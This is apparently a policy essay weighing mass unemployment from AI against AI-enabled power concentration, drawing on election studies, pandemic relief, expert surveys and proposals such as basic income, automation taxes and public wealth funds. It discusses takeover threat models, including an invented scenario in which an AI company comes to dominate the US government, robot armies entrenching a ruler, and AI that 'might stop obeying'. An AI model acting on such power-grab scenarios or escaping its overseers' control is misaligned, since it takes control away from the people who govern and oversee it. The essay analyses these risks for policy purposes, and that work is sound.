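Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, studied 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. They estimate that far-right parties increase their vote share by about 30% in the five years after a financial crisis, so a party with 10% of the vote would reach 13%. Far-left parties did not gain in the same way. Most of the effect disappeared within ten years.

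Governing also became harder. Since the Second World War, governing parties' share of the vote has been about 4 percentage points lower in the five years after a crisis than in normal times, and parliaments have contained about one more party. This could slow relief just when people need it.

Whether a slump caused by AI would have the same effect depends partly on whether it brought down banks. Funke and colleagues estimate that, after 1950, the far right gained about 36% in the five years following a financial crisis but only 9% following an ordinary recession. They conclude that financial crises are unusually disruptive, perhaps because voters blame politicians for them and resent paying to rescue banks. However, their estimate for very deep recessions without a financial crisis is 29%, and it is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or larger than after a financial crisis. Between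 the wars, the far right gained after every kind of recession.

Voters might also treat mass layoffs more like a financial crisis than a natural disaster, because they could name the companies that chose the layoffs and profited from them. In Citrini's scenario, voters would have both layoffs and a financial crisis to resent, since the layoffs eventually lead to loan defaults and a market crash.

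Democracy can survive a rise in the far-right vote, though. France, Sweden and the Netherlands all had large far-right gains after 2008 and still hold competitive elections. Funke and colleagues also count populist parties that accept elections, such as the UK Independence Party, as far right.

### Robots, imports and the radical right

Industrial robots offer a closer comparison with AI, because they displaced some workers while the economy kept growing. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure in three steps:

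1. They predicted which jobs someone with that person's characteristics would probably have had before robots spread.
2. They scored how easily machines could do those jobs.
3. They combined this with how fast the person's country was adopting robots.

This method can count a former welder who now drives a taxi as exposed to robots, even though his current job is not. People who were more exposed were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

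In an earlier working paper, Anelli and the same colleagues found that exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. To check that local politics wasn't driving the result, they predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries.

Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of trade unions may partly explain why people who lose out to machines turn to the political right. Research by Anelli and co-authors on 15 countries found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. Union decline might also help explain the contrast with Germany, where the unemployed had strong workers' parties to turn to. If so, the political effect of AI would depend on which organisations reached displaced workers first.

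Studies of the United States suggest that such effects can decide an election. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect could change the result.

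David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that places facing more competition from Chinese imports moved towards Republicans in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, the places with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while the rest became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both groups. The same economic shock can push communities in opposite directions, which makes it harder for them to agree on a remedy.

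AI has so far displaced too few people for studies of this kind to reveal much about its own effect on elections.

### Would the rich block relief?

Job losses would be less dangerous to democracy if the government quickly replaced the lost income. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, doubts that the United States is well placed to do this. He thinks the damage would probably have been limited if AI had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and the government enforced competition law. Today, a handful of billionaires have enormous wealth and political influence, which he argues is both a cause and a result of low taxes on capital, weak protection for workers and cuts to public programmes. Concentrated power would then make the economic harm worse, unless that harm provoked a successful revolt against the oligarchy.

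The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz reaches a related conclusion. In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), he argues that companies leading in a new technology can keep their market power for decades if the government doesn't restrain them. Their owners collect much of the gain, and inequality of wealth leads to inequality of political influence. Kurz's argument is weaker if competitors keep AI companies' profits low, as they have so far, but Krugman's would still apply because the rich already have this influence.

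The response to the pandemic is a good test of both arguments. American unemployment rose to almost 15% in April 2020. By then Congress had passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The package added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and sent most adults $1,200. Someone who had lost a job paying $800 a week and qualified for $400 in ordinary benefits would have received $1,000 a week. Britain paid up to 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them.

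Governments can provide generous relief even when wealth is concentrated. The United States was already very unequal in 2020, but pandemic relief helped reduce poverty to 7.8% in 2021, then the lowest rate on record by the Census Bureau's supplemental measure.

But owners had little reason to oppose this relief. The government borrowed the money at very low interest rates instead of taxing them, and their customers kept spending. People also expected the emergency to end. Support for the relief weakened as the emergency went on. The extra $600 expired in July 2020, and Congress took until December to agree on $300. Poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022, after most of the aid had stopped.

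Automation could require a government to replace lost wages every year. If a government with an income of $100 borrowed $20 a year to do this, its debt would grow by $40 in two years and $200 in ten, before interest. It would eventually have to tax owners, unless output grew very quickly. It would also lose revenue as wages fell. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment provided just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. If a tenth of wages disappeared and nothing replaced the tax on them, US revenue would fall by almost 7%.

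The pandemic showed that a government can replace lost incomes within weeks, which makes a short economic crisis less likely to become a political crisis. This doesn't refute Krugman, though, because Congress never had to ask owners to permanently fund other people's incomes.

### From millions of jobs to most jobs

Autor and others estimate that Chinese imports eliminated roughly 2 million US jobs over about 12 years. If unemployment rose to 20%, the top of Amodei's forecast, about 27 million more Americans would be out of work than now. That is about 13 times as many people, but the effect on votes may not grow in proportion. De Bromhead and colleagues found some signs that each further fall in output added less to the fascist vote, though these were statistically significant only in their smaller samples.

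AI might also affect different people than robots and imports, which mainly hurt industrial workers in particular regions. AI threatens office workers, who often live in large cities and vote differently. Germany's experience is a reason to watch people who still have work as well as those who have lost it. Freelancers and small-business owners could lose much of their income to AI without appearing in the unemployment figures.

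If most people lost their jobs, they could vote to tax AI owners, so they might not need an authoritarian to help them. In an article from Bocconi University, Colantone is fairly optimistic about redistribution because firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and create income to share. A government facing wage collapse might have a rapidly growing income to divide, unlike Brüning's government, which had to divide a shrinking one.

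Older democracies have survived unemployment of 10% to 20%, although extremist parties would probably gain a few percentage points of the vote if unemployment that high lasted several years without adequate relief. That could change who governs in a closely divided country. No long-established democracy has had half its workers unemployed, so studies of past elections offer very little guidance about automation on that scale.

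## Which harm is likelier, sooner and harder to undo?

A deep slump is more likely within ten years than an AI-enabled dictatorship in an established democracy, but the dictatorship would probably be much harder to end. It is less certain which harm would come first. Some job losses will probably come before any seizure of power, but a full wage collapse would probably come after the period when a seizure is most likely.

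### How likely is each?

US unemployment has reached 10% three times since the Second World War, in 1982, 2009 and 2020. If slumps this severe kept happening at the same rate, there would be roughly a 30% chance of one in any ten years, even without AI. The United States has never had a successful coup, so its history shows only that the chance of one has been low so far.

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Anthropic, explained why he had become worried about AI. He gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would pass 10% within five years if nobody intervened. Based on the US unemployment record since the war, the chance would be roughly 10% even without AI.

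The most severe versions of the two harms are harder to compare. Barnett's guesses imply that the chance of wages falling below subsistence within ten years is well under one in three. Davidson's guess about an AI-enabled coup in the United States comes to about 3.5% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over time. Neither figure comes from data, so we can't use them to tell which harm is more likely.

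AI may be more likely to entrench existing autocrats than to cause an economic collapse or create a new dictatorship. 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If AI takes over the work of police, censors and informers, the rulers of those countries become harder to remove. Amodei thinks this may be the default outcome in China, which already uses AI for surveillance. A comparison that counts only new dictatorships would leave out this harm.

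### Why job losses might come first

An employer can replace workers without AGI or anyone's permission if software does part of their job well enough and costs less. Carlini therefore expects different harms to arrive as AI becomes capable enough to cause them: large-scale phishing with models barely better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance with slightly better ones, and mass unemployment with much better ones.

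In Carlini's account, job losses lead to concentrated wealth. Part of a taxi fare now goes to the driver, but if the car drives itself, the whole fare goes to the company that owns it. Carlini expects the same change in call centres and many other services, and worries that companies could eventually become rich enough to dictate laws. Dictators would gain too, because they might need to keep only a tiny group content, instead of the 10% to 20% of the population they may need now.

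Even fast adoption takes years. The driverless-taxi company Waymo went from 10,000 trips a week in November 2023 to 150,000 trips a week one year later. Carlini calculated that Waymo would need at least three more years of fifteenfold growth to overtake Uber.

Software shows a similar delay. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that this proved largely true at Anthropic, while the figure at most other businesses was 20% to 40%. An AI company can evidently automate most of a job with its own systems well before its customers do.

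Amodei allows for this delay. In January 2026 he thought AI able to do most or all jobs might be only one or two years away, but that employers might take up to five years to replace half of entry-level office workers. He also warns against counting on a long delay, because start-ups built around AI could take business from companies that are slow to change.

### Why a power grab might come first

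Automating an economy takes millions of decisions by employers, customers and regulators, as well as robots for physical work. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. If that research sped up enough to give one developer a large lead, the developer could have extraordinary capabilities while most people still had jobs.

In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, power begins to concentrate before most people lose their jobs, and the job losses then make the government more dependent on AI companies. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a single council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president tries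 to block an Apex merger, but gives up after the council's AI models predict economic collapse. By 2035, Apex and its partner no longer need to seize control openly, though they are powerful enough to do so.

Economists who expect slow change give some support to this order, perhaps unintentionally. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the economists still expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall only from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. To explain their growth forecasts, economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres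 take years to build.

If businesses adopt AI slowly, the delay would protect workers for years after AI could do their jobs. It would give much less protection against a power grab by a developer that already had the AI. But anyone plotting a power grab would still need to get AI loyal to them into the army and the ministries, which often adopt technology slowly too. Slow adoption would therefore delay most kinds of power grab as well, unless a war or a race with another country made the government hurry.

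The answer depends most on how fast AI progresses. Carlini accepts that his argument for dealing with near-term harms first would fail if AI went from generally capable to far beyond human ability within days or weeks. He was writing about human extinction, but the same applies to a power grab, because a society can learn from early job losses only if it has time to react to them.

Job losses in a few occupations will most likely come first, and may already have begun among young office workers. The danger of a power grab would probably peak next, when developers automate their research and governments start handing work to AI. Wages would probably collapse last, because that would require robots in nearly every industry. If so, most people could still strike, and most soldiers could still refuse orders, when a power grab was most likely.

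### Can a country recover?

Lower interest rates and public spending can end a slump, but how quickly they work varies a lot. US unemployment fell from almost 15% in April 2020 to below 4% by the end of 2021, but after the financial crisis it took six years to fall from 10% to 5%. Recovery also doesn't give people back the houses they lost or the years they spent out of work.

Dictatorships also end, but usually because people the ruler depends on turn against him or because a foreign army invades. In 1974, Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than 40 years. The Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, according to 80,000 Hours, and fell when Vietnam invaded. An army of obedient robots would not turn against a ruler, and if he dominated the whole world, there would be no foreign army to remove him.

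Having several great powers might not help either. Amodei points out that if they had equally good AI, they might be unable to conquer one another, but each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with.

These are reasons to expect an AI-run dictatorship to last, but nobody has observed one. It might be fragile in its first months, before robots had replaced most soldiers and while people still disagreed about who was in charge. The ruler's allies could turn on each other, or the AI might stop obeying. An entrenched ruler is nearly by definition one whom citizens can't remove, so the important question is how long a ruler would need to become entrenched.

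People who worry more about wages reply that wage collapse would be permanent too, because cutting interest rates would not make employers want workers again. Even then, a government could replace the lost income. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that the United States could not have a permanent underclass while it remained a democracy. Few people in either main party believe in completely free markets on principle, and voters from both share a dislike of AI. He expects that the government would have to respond if AI hurt most voters.

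Voters can recover lost income from AI owners only if the government they elect can tax those owners. If an American AI company took over the work of Philippine call centres, much of the profit would arise in the United States. Filipinos can't vote there, and their own government might be unable to tax that profit, so a wage collapse in the Philippines could last even if every democracy survived.

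| Harm | What could end it | What could prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Demand slump | Lower interest rates, public spending | Political deadlock, high inflation |
| Wage collapse | Regular payments to everyone | A government that refuses to pay or can't tax AI owners |
| AI-enabled dictatorship in one country | Disloyal allies, disobedient AI, foreign intervention | Robot soldiers, nuclear weapons |
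| Extreme power concentration | A split among the rulers, or loss of control over the AI | No rival anywhere strong enough to intervene |

In a rich democracy, the claim that a wage collapse would be permanent depends on people also losing political power. If they did, the economic harm might last as long as the regime.

### A worked example with invented numbers

We can see how the ranking depends on these judgements by multiplying the chance of each harm by the damage it would do in a year and the number of years it would last. The numbers below are invented and describe a single country.

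| | Economic collapse | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting within ten years | 20% | 3% |
| Harm per year | 10 points | 20 points |
| Duration | 6 years | 30 years |
| Harm if it happens | 60 points | 600 points |
| Expected harm | 12 points | 18 points |

The dictatorship is the greater risk here, although it is much less likely. In general, this is true whenever:

chance of dictatorship / chance of collapse > harm if the economy collapses / harm if a dictatorship begins

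The right-hand side is 60/600, or one tenth, so the ranking flips when the dictatorship is a tenth as likely as the collapse, which here means a 2% chance. It would also flip if the dictatorship lasted less than 20 years or the collapse lasted more than nine years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Economic collapse | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 |
| The chance of dictatorship is 1% | 12 | 6 |
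| The government sends no help and the collapse lasts 20 years | 40 | 18 |
| The collapse spreads to ten countries of the same size | 120 | 18 |
| Harm counts for 5% less with each year of delay | 10 | 9 |
| One dictatorship in ten lasts 1,000 years | 12 | 76 |

None of these changes is absurd. Slumps spread between countries, for instance, whereas a coup in one country may not affect its neighbours. Economists routinely value future money less than present money, partly because people will probably be richer later, but many philosophers object to discounting future suffering in the same way.

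The harm per year is just as open to dispute. 80,000 Hours considers two reasons why life under extremely concentrated power might be tolerable, though it finds neither very convincing. AI could make nearly everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, and rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents. If a year of dictatorship were no worse than a year of economic collapse, the expected harm from dictatorship would fall to 9 points. Under rulers like the Khmer Rouge, the estimate of 20 points a year would be far too low.

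Much of the disagreement about which harm is worse probably comes from how much weight people give to the possibility of a thousand-year dictatorship. Anyone who takes seriously even a small chance of near-permanent rule will rank concentrated power first under almost any other assumptions. Someone who thinks all regimes eventually fall, or who cares mainly about people alive today, will pay more attention to which harm is more likely.

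### When one harm makes the other likelier

The example so far treats the two risks separately. Suppose instead that the chance of a dictatorship is 9% if the economy collapses and 1.5% if it doesn't. The overall chance is still 3%:

20% × 9% + 80% × 1.5% = 3%

Preventing the collapse would now avoid 12 points of harm from the collapse itself and another 9 by halving the chance of a dictatorship. That makes 21 points, compared with 18 for preventing the dictatorship. If both take the same resources to prevent, the collapse should come first, even though its own expected harm is smaller.

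The worst case, in which both happen, is also more likely here, at 1.8% rather than the 0.6% it would be if the risks were independent. Together they could do more harm than the two would add up to separately, because a dictator might refuse to support people who had lost their wages. A collapse that would last six years under a democracy could then last 30.

All this assumes that the collapse would help to cause the dictatorship. If rapid AI progress caused both, the two would still tend to occur together, but preventing the collapse would avoid only its own 12 points. The interwar elections are some evidence that economic distress contributes, although the slump alone explained less than half of the rise in Germany's fascist vote. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes from different AI risks are probably correlated, but they did not ask their experts how likely several were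 to happen together.

A fictional chain of events in Barak's essay shows how the connection might work without any would-be dictator:

1. People blame AI for large job losses, and public opposition slows the building of data centres.
2. Computing power becomes scarce, and AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers.
3. Terrorists use AI in an attack, and the government stops the general release of new models.
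4. Only AI companies and national security agencies can now use the best systems.
5. China begins a secret AI programme of its own, and one side is eventually tempted to strike first.

Here, opposition to AI makes access to it more unequal. It could also have the opposite effect if angry voters demanded laws restraining AI owners before the owners became too powerful to control. So job losses wouldn't necessarily make a power grab more likely, especially if they came early and gradually.

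### Who considers which harm worse?

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it ranks the risk of AI systems seizing power higher. Its ranking depends on how likely and severe a problem is, but also on how many people already work on it and whether more work would help. The organisation knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, whereas economists have studied automation for decades. Somebody could therefore agree with the ranking and still think economic collapse is more likely.

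Some contributors to AI safety forums call economic breakdown the greater immediate threat. They argue that mass unemployment is much more likely than a sudden catastrophe, and that long periods without work kill people through stress, addiction and suicide, though the number of deaths is disputed. But they mainly compare economic breakdown with wars and human extinction rather than with concentrated power, and some of them list growing corporate power among the results of unemployment. Their view therefore conflicts less with that of 80,000 Hours than it seems to.

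Amodei treats the seizure of power and economic disruption as separate risks and doesn't say which is worse. He expects the short-term shock to jobs to be unprecedented, but writes that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him. He does rank the groups that might misuse AI to gain power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He puts the companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He heads such a company, so he has an interest in ranking them last. Kahn describes the essay as partly a marketing message, though a sincere one.

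Barak is more optimistic and expects the coming years to go well overall. He sorts the ways they could go badly into five groups: misuse of AI for attacks, loss of control over AI, concentration of power among a few people, a global shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. If they go badly, he guesses that the hot mess is the most likely way. He counts a permanent underclass as part of concentration of power, so he treats extreme inequality as one way for a few people to gain control. That makes it hard to say which of the two harms he considers worse, but he says he would not want to live under a small unelected group even if everyone were well off.

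Some economists expect neither harm on a large scale. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection that it would raise US output by just 1.5% by 2035. AI with so little effect would hardly make most workers unnecessary or let one company outgrow a country. But Acemoglu based his figure on the tasks AI seemed able to do at the time, and AI can now do far more. He also thinks labour's share of income will probably fall even as productivity rises.

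### What surveys have found

Few surveys compare AI risks with each other. The International AI Safety Report catalogues the risks, but Saeri and colleagues found few attempts to rank them before their own study. Experts in that study mostly rated one risk at a time.

Saeri and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison when they asked all the experts to pick, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them over the next five years. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The combined risk of inequality and unemployment was not among the top five.

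Experts also rated power centralization as the more severe risk if governments and companies take no new precautions. They gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030, with a margin of error from 12% to 25%. It was among the five risks with the highest average severity, while inequality and unemployment was not. With cost-effective precautions, they gave both risks an 11% chance of catastrophe.

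These results show what AI risk specialists worry about, which may differ from what will happen. Some of them volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts can more easily imagine a security disaster reaching the top of the severity scale than they would a gradual social change. That could have lowered the ratings for unemployment.

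Economists forecast much milder effects. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year and the share of people in the labour force to fall slightly, by about as much as an ageing population would explain.

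They made these forecasts while expecting AI to improve a great deal. On average, economists gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI could do nearly all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table shows what they expected in the rapid scenario.

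| Measure | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 59.1% | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 75% | 80% |

Economists expect rapid AI progress to make wealth more concentrated without ending most people's work. About half of the fall in the labour force by 2050 would be due to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs, which is serious but spread over 25 years. The richest tenth last held 80% of US wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These forecasts rule out neither harm, because the questions covered wealth but not political power, and people can remain in the labour force even if their pay collapses.

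Forecasts can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all human occupations, they gave a date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain unless the researchers had few firm views about either question.

Karger and colleagues finished their survey in February 2026. AI agents have become much better at freelance work since then, so economists might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. That alone would not bring them to agree about jobs, because most of their long-run disagreement is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it will arrive.

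## Do remedies for one harm worsen the other?

A government that replaces lost wages also gains the power to withhold that income. Many remedies have a similar side effect because they give someone new control over money or technology. Careful design could avoid some of these side effects, and a few measures might reduce both harms.

### Basic income

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of US GDP. A basic income of this size would support spending in a slump and keep most people from destitution if wages collapsed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that experiments have generally found little effect on how much people work, though no country has made such a payment permanent.

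The payment also has to keep up with the economy. Suppose it starts at a fifth of average income and rises only with prices. If the economy grows by 18% a year, the payment will be worth less than 1% of average income after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to national income or to the total stock of capital, but they expect owners of capital to lobby against this.

A ruler who controlled everyone's income could threaten to cut off critics. But a basic income could also make people harder to intimidate, because an official who resigned over an illegal order would still have something to live on, and strikers could hold out longer. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the ruler can stop one person's payment, so automatic payments that courts can enforce would be safer than benefits that officials grant case by case.

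Automatic payments would also arrive sooner. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026) reports that a plan OpenAI published in April includes automatic triggers for the safety net. If rising unemployment activated them, help could start without the months of political argument in Citrini's scenario.

### Taxing automation

A tax on each automated task would slow layoffs directly. In the earlier example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI saves a firm $70 on each $100 job, and each layoff costs the industry $35 in sales. With very many firms, a $35 tax would cut automation from 70% of tasks to 35%, the level that earns the industry the most. It would also raise $12.25 for every original job, half of what workers had lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then found better-paid work, each layoff would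 cost the industry less in sales, and the tax could fall.

A tax on profits would not slow automation in this model, because a firm that keeps 70 cents of each dollar of profit still earns the most at the same level of automation. Making firms share profits with their workers would reduce automation slightly. If two competing firms each gave workers half of their profits, they would automate 50% of tasks instead of 52.5%. With very many firms, profit sharing would make no difference.

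In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) oppose taxing robots and compute for now, because this would discourage investment that makes a country richer. They prefer taxes on AI services that consumers buy, such as a fee per token, the small unit of text that language models process. They would exempt businesses. This protects investment, but the tax would do little to slow layoffs, because employers replacing workers wouldn't pay it. Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the article.

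Even a broader token tax might raise little in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that almost all income goes to owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. Economists also disagree about when to start taxing AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes worthwhile when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

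An automation tax would do little to prevent a power grab. It would mainly affect employers that buy AI, and a developer using its own AI for research might not pay it at all.

### A global tax on capital

The French economist Thomas Piketty called for a worldwide tax on wealth in 2013, arguing that inequality tends to grow without limit. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. Extra hammers used to be of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Robots that needed no workers would remove that limit. Robot owners' share of income would approach 100%, and those who started richest and saved most would own a growing share of the world's wealth.

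Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They suggest that the Gini for income might reach 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

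One proposed remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, especially large inheritances. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than a tax on other capital.

A country that taxed capital when others did not could quickly lose investment to them. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, reinvests all the returns, and puts all new investment in the country with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, after about eight years that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100% a year, it has three times as much after one year. Trammell and Patel worry that a country attracting capital like this could outgrow the rest of the world and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. A badly coordinated tax might therefore help create the dominant power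 that other remedies are supposed to prevent.

### Who would pay a capital tax?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme assumptions. Either people would have to become useless at every task, or capital would have to keep growing without limit, which requires high returns forever. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want a 3% return on top, each additional machine has to return more than 33% a year for capital to keep growing, however many machines already exist.

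Albrecht also expects workers to bear much of the burden of a capital tax. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 50% tax on returns requires investments to earn 10% before tax. Firms then build less, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would keep investors from avoiding it by moving capital abroad, but people could still save less.

This objection is strong while most people live on wages, but it weakens as automation advances. In the country with 99,000 chips, wages are such a small part of income that a tax on owners could easily make up for any fall in pay. The economic case for taxing capital is therefore strongest late in automation, when owners may also be most able to resist the tax.

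Tom Holden, in a reply reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, favours taxing consumption because he thinks consumption matters more than ownership. Korinek and Lockwood also favour consumption taxes, partly because they don't discourage investment. But suppose an AI owner makes $10 billion in a year, spends $10 million and puts the rest into data centres. A 20% consumption tax would cost her $2 million, and her control over compute would keep growing. Such a tax could fund a basic income but would barely limit the power of owners who reinvest. This is partly why Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of capital.

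Mowshowitz thinks redistribution would be cheap and easy if voters kept control of the government, but that any support would be charity if they lost it. Like Krugman's argument about oligarchy, this view makes protecting democracy part of the remedy for lost wages.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, doubts there would be much of a problem. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that ownership would matter less if robots could make everything for everyone, and that people would still pay for human work. But abundant goods would not help someone with no income unless owners or governments gave the goods away.

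### What Norway and Alaska do with oil money

A public wealth fund could give people an income from capital they own together. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value Norway's fund at $2.2 trillion, or almost $400,000 per Norwegian. Norway built it from oil revenue and invests it abroad. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, roughly $12,000 per person, through its ordinary budget rather than paying citizens a dividend. The fund now contributes more to that budget than oil does.

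Alaska's Permanent Fund has more than $80 billion and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but residents have no firm right to the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. If Alaskans had depended on the dividend for all their income, they would have lost about half of that income.

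### Owning part of AI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed that six large AI and technology companies each give the US government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke estimate that the shares would be worth $800 billion, or about $2,400 per American. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year for ten years while their price grew by 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion and have no shares left. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund like Norway's instead.

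Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a much larger fund, which would own 50% of major AI companies. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values the fund at $7 trillion and criticises the plan, partly because AI companies differ greatly from the industries that usually finance such funds.

If the funds paid out 4% of their value each year, Altman's would give each American about $94 and Sanders's about $820. Neither would replace a salary. But if AI made these companies 20 times as valuable, Sanders's fund would pay each person about $16,000 a year, possibly just when people needed it. Korinek and Lockwood support public investment in AI companies as this kind of insurance. The insurance would fail if competition kept AI developers' profits low and most of the gains went to chip owners or other businesses, so a fund that owned a little of everything would be safer.

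Governments could also collect shares as a tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that create public ownership of generative AI companies. Growiec and colleagues consider "universal basic capital", which gives each person rights to a share of capital income. The payments would grow with the capital stock without needing adjustment. They say people should not be able to sell their shares, because sales could concentrate ownership again.

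Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring power over a company. Under Anthropic's current voting rules, a fund with half of the Class A shares, which the public can buy, would have only about a quarter of the vote. People could receive a large part of the profits and still have almost no say in what the AI does.

If the shares carried real voting power, the government would gain control over the companies. Even a stake without control could make it less willing to regulate them, since fines and lawsuits would reduce the value of its own investment. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. An independent fund with small stakes in many companies, like Norway's, would carry less of this risk than stakes that a president negotiates personally. Wilkins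 and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

### Promises, proposals and public compute

AI companies themselves have begun to offer shares. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" for problems caused by AI, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*. Those shares would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation of its stock market debut. Musk said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX.

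A windfall clause is a company's promise to share its gains widely if it makes a transformative breakthrough. Suppose a company promises half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion, which is about 1% of world output. A profit of $3 trillion would then provide $1 trillion, or about $125 for each person in the world. A company gives up little by making this promise while such profits seem remote. But a company with profits that large might also be powerful enough to avoid paying, so the promise would need to be a contract that courts could enforce.

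Other countries are considering funds too. Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain in *A Piece of the Machine*. The fund would collect payments or stakes when public data, investment or infrastructure helped a company succeed, and could pay into savings accounts for young people, according to Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*. The article also cites a poll in which 65% of Britons expected AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected a fair distribution. Malaysia's government is studying a fund but has not said who would finance it, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*.

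Countries that mostly import AI would struggle to finance remedies. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners end up with about 70% of a country's capital, or nearly all of it if AI does whole jobs and its owners take a growing share of output. Such a country could tax sales of AI services at home but would have little claim on profits made abroad.

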